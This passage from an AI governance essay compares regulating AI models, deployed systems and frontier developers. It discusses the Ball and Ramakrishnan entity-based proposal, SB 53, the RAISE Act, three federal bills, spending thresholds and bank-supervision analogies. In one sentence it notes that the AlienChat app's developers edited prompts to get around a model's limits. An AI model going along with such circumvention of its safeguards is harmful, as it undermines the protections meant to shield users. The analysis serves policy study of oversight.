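The case also shows a practical advantage of system-level rules. The model came from abroad, where a Shanghai court may have little power to make anyone retrain it, but the court did have power over the people who wrote the prompts and collected the fees.

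### Too many systems, changing too often

The fifty banks in the earlier example had 150 systems built on one model, and systems also change often. Developers of popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* At two versions a day, testing each one for five staff-days would take a bank about 3,650 staff-days a year, or the full-time work of about 16 people.

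One option is to test a system only after important changes, as banks were supposed to do with their models. A regulator could list the changes that count, such as a new tool, a higher payment limit or the removal of a filter. Edits to the instructions would be harder to classify. Developers make them all the time and most are trivial, but the AlienChat developers used such edits to get around the model's limits.

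Responsibility can also be hard to trace when a system combines parts from several companies. Suppose the refund agent uses one company's model, another's harness, a third's filter and the bank's own fee table. After an update, the harness shortens long documents to save money and cuts off the last page of the table, which lists the fees the bank never refunds. The agent starts refunding those fees. Each supplier can truthfully report that its part passed its tests. Only the bank could have tested the whole system, so a system-level rule would probably make it responsible, even though it may not have known about the update.

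System-level safeguards also don't constrain someone who steals the model's parameters, so oversight of the system depends on the developer's security. This is one reason to oversee the developer.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal for "entity-based" regulation with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in July 2025. It covers only the risks of the most advanced AI. Their sample law would apply to any company that had spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could instead count only spending on computation.

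Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for starting with the company:

- **Some risks don't come from any one model.** A spy could steal the method for training a powerful model, or a developer could quietly abolish an internal safety committee.
- **Models can be more dangerous together.** A developer might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Tests of each one separately could miss what they can do in combination.
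- **Companies change more slowly than technology.** Between five and ten American firms work at the frontier, and legislators can follow their spending more easily than new training methods.
- **A trigger based on danger discourages testing.** If the law applied only once a developer had found a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

They also think this approach avoids most arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered company would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

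One argument for overseeing the developer comes from comparing AI with medicine and finance. A drug that has left the factory normally doesn't become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it makes a mistake. Fable 5 is more like the financial product, since within about six weeks Anthropic twice changed what it would block.

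Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about what duties their proposal should impose. They describe a range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. A company-based trigger could therefore lead to a very weak law or a very strict one.

### State laws and federal bills

By August 2026, three states had passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best known. At the start of December 2026, none of the three most prominent proposals in Congress had become law. The descriptions of these proposals here follow *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer.

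| Law or proposal | Trigger | Duty-bearer | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two tests, since amendments in 2026 | Developer | Similar, with a state office to oversee developers |
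| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | A model that the government considers dangerous, for the power to block it | Developer | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Release of an advanced model | Developer | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | For liability, a model's unintended action against someone else | Developer | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

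Developers bear the main duties in all five, but most of the triggers are based on a model. The two state laws are hybrids because their heavier duties depend on both a model's training and a company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step towards a trigger based only on the company.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards overseeing the company itself. Evaluators who work inside a developer can see its security practices, internal uses of AI and unreleased models, whatever the product. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

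Companies already organise some of this work above the model level. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and applies it to each new model the laws cover.

The weakness of the state laws is that developers largely write their own safety rules. In August, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that no existing law or proposal required those rules to be adequate. It also said that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments over the previous two years. The MONITOR Act would partly answer this criticism because it would let an official refuse to approve a model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not define in advance what counts as safe enough.

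### Whom would a spending test miss?

The table applies the $1 billion test and California's law to four invented companies.

| Company | $1 billion spending test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory that spends $3 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has almost no revenue | Covered | Covered, but without the heavier duties |
| Large laboratory that spends $2 billion and keeps every model below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
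| Start-up that spends $200 million and distils a strong model with 5 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bank that builds a refund agent on a licensed model | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test works better for the two large laboratories. A developer can be dangerous before it has many customers, so revenue is a poor sign of risk. The spending test also covers a company that gets its results from many small models or from heavy computation at run time.

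A company might try to avoid the test by dividing its research among four subsidiaries that spend $400 million each, but this problem seems manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. California's legislators already add affiliates' revenue to a company's own.

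The start-up in the table is a more serious problem for entity-based regulation. If small companies can match the best models of a year or two ago, their models may be able to help with the same attacks that worried regulators then. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover this start-up, but also many companies whose models pose no unusual danger, and another start-up could distil a similar model for less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may not be enough once dangerous abilities are this widespread. They say they have no very good answer, and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international coordination. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the strongest models.

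Publishing a model's parameters causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer that spends $2 billion a year is deciding whether to publish a model. An entity-based law could influence that decision by making the developer test the model, consider what people might do with it and explain its choice. But somebody who then removed the safety training and offered the result to criminals would spend far too little for the law to cover them, so it would do little about what happens after publication.

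Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave downstream uses out of their proposal. They don't discuss how to regulate narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they accept that some uses may need their own rules. A billion-dollar developer could have excellent security and testing while one of its customers set a reckless payment limit. Even if such a developer had made the model behind AlienChat, Shanghai would still have needed a rule for the app's builders.

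### How supervisors examine a bank

Bank examiners can review both the institution and its models. They rate a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and some work full-time at the largest banks. They can also ask to see the file on a single model, such as a credit scorecard. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a precedent for rules that vary with a company's type and size.

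JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new risk measure in 2012, but an examiner looking at the whole office could have asked why the office was replacing a measure whose limit it had just exceeded.

A bank's compliance with fair lending law can also depend on its overall pattern of decisions, as *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) points out. The paper, by researchers at Santander's AI lab, uses a constructed example to show that every part of a lending process can pass its own check while the overall pattern is unfair.

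Their example involves a score that the bank lowers when it is less certain about an applicant:

adjusted score = estimated score − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two equally reliable applicants both have an estimated score of 210. With a caution factor of 1, the bank subtracts the full uncertainty from each score. One applicant has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 5, so the adjusted score is 205. The other has a short history and an uncertainty of 25, so the adjusted score is 185. With a cutoff of 200, the bank accepts the first and rejects the second. An automatic check that applicants with the same adjusted score always get the same decision would pass. But if people with short histories are mostly young or recent immigrants, the bank will turn away many reliable borrowers from those groups. An examiner would notice this only by comparing approval rates across the bank.

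Several people have proposed borrowing more from financial regulation. An article on the legal site Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

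The comparison with banks is weaker in two respects. A bank of any size normally needs a charter before it can take deposits, so even the smallest has a supervisor, and size mainly affects how closely that supervisor looks. If oversight began at a spending threshold, a developer just below it would have no supervisor. Examiners can also judge a bank's strength fairly well by its capital, meaning the losses it could absorb before it failed. There is no equivalent measure for an AI developer, so an examiner might end up checking whether the company had followed its own procedures.

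Examining the institution also doesn't replace examining what it builds. ECB inspectors found thousands of deficiencies in models at banks that had been under supervision for years.
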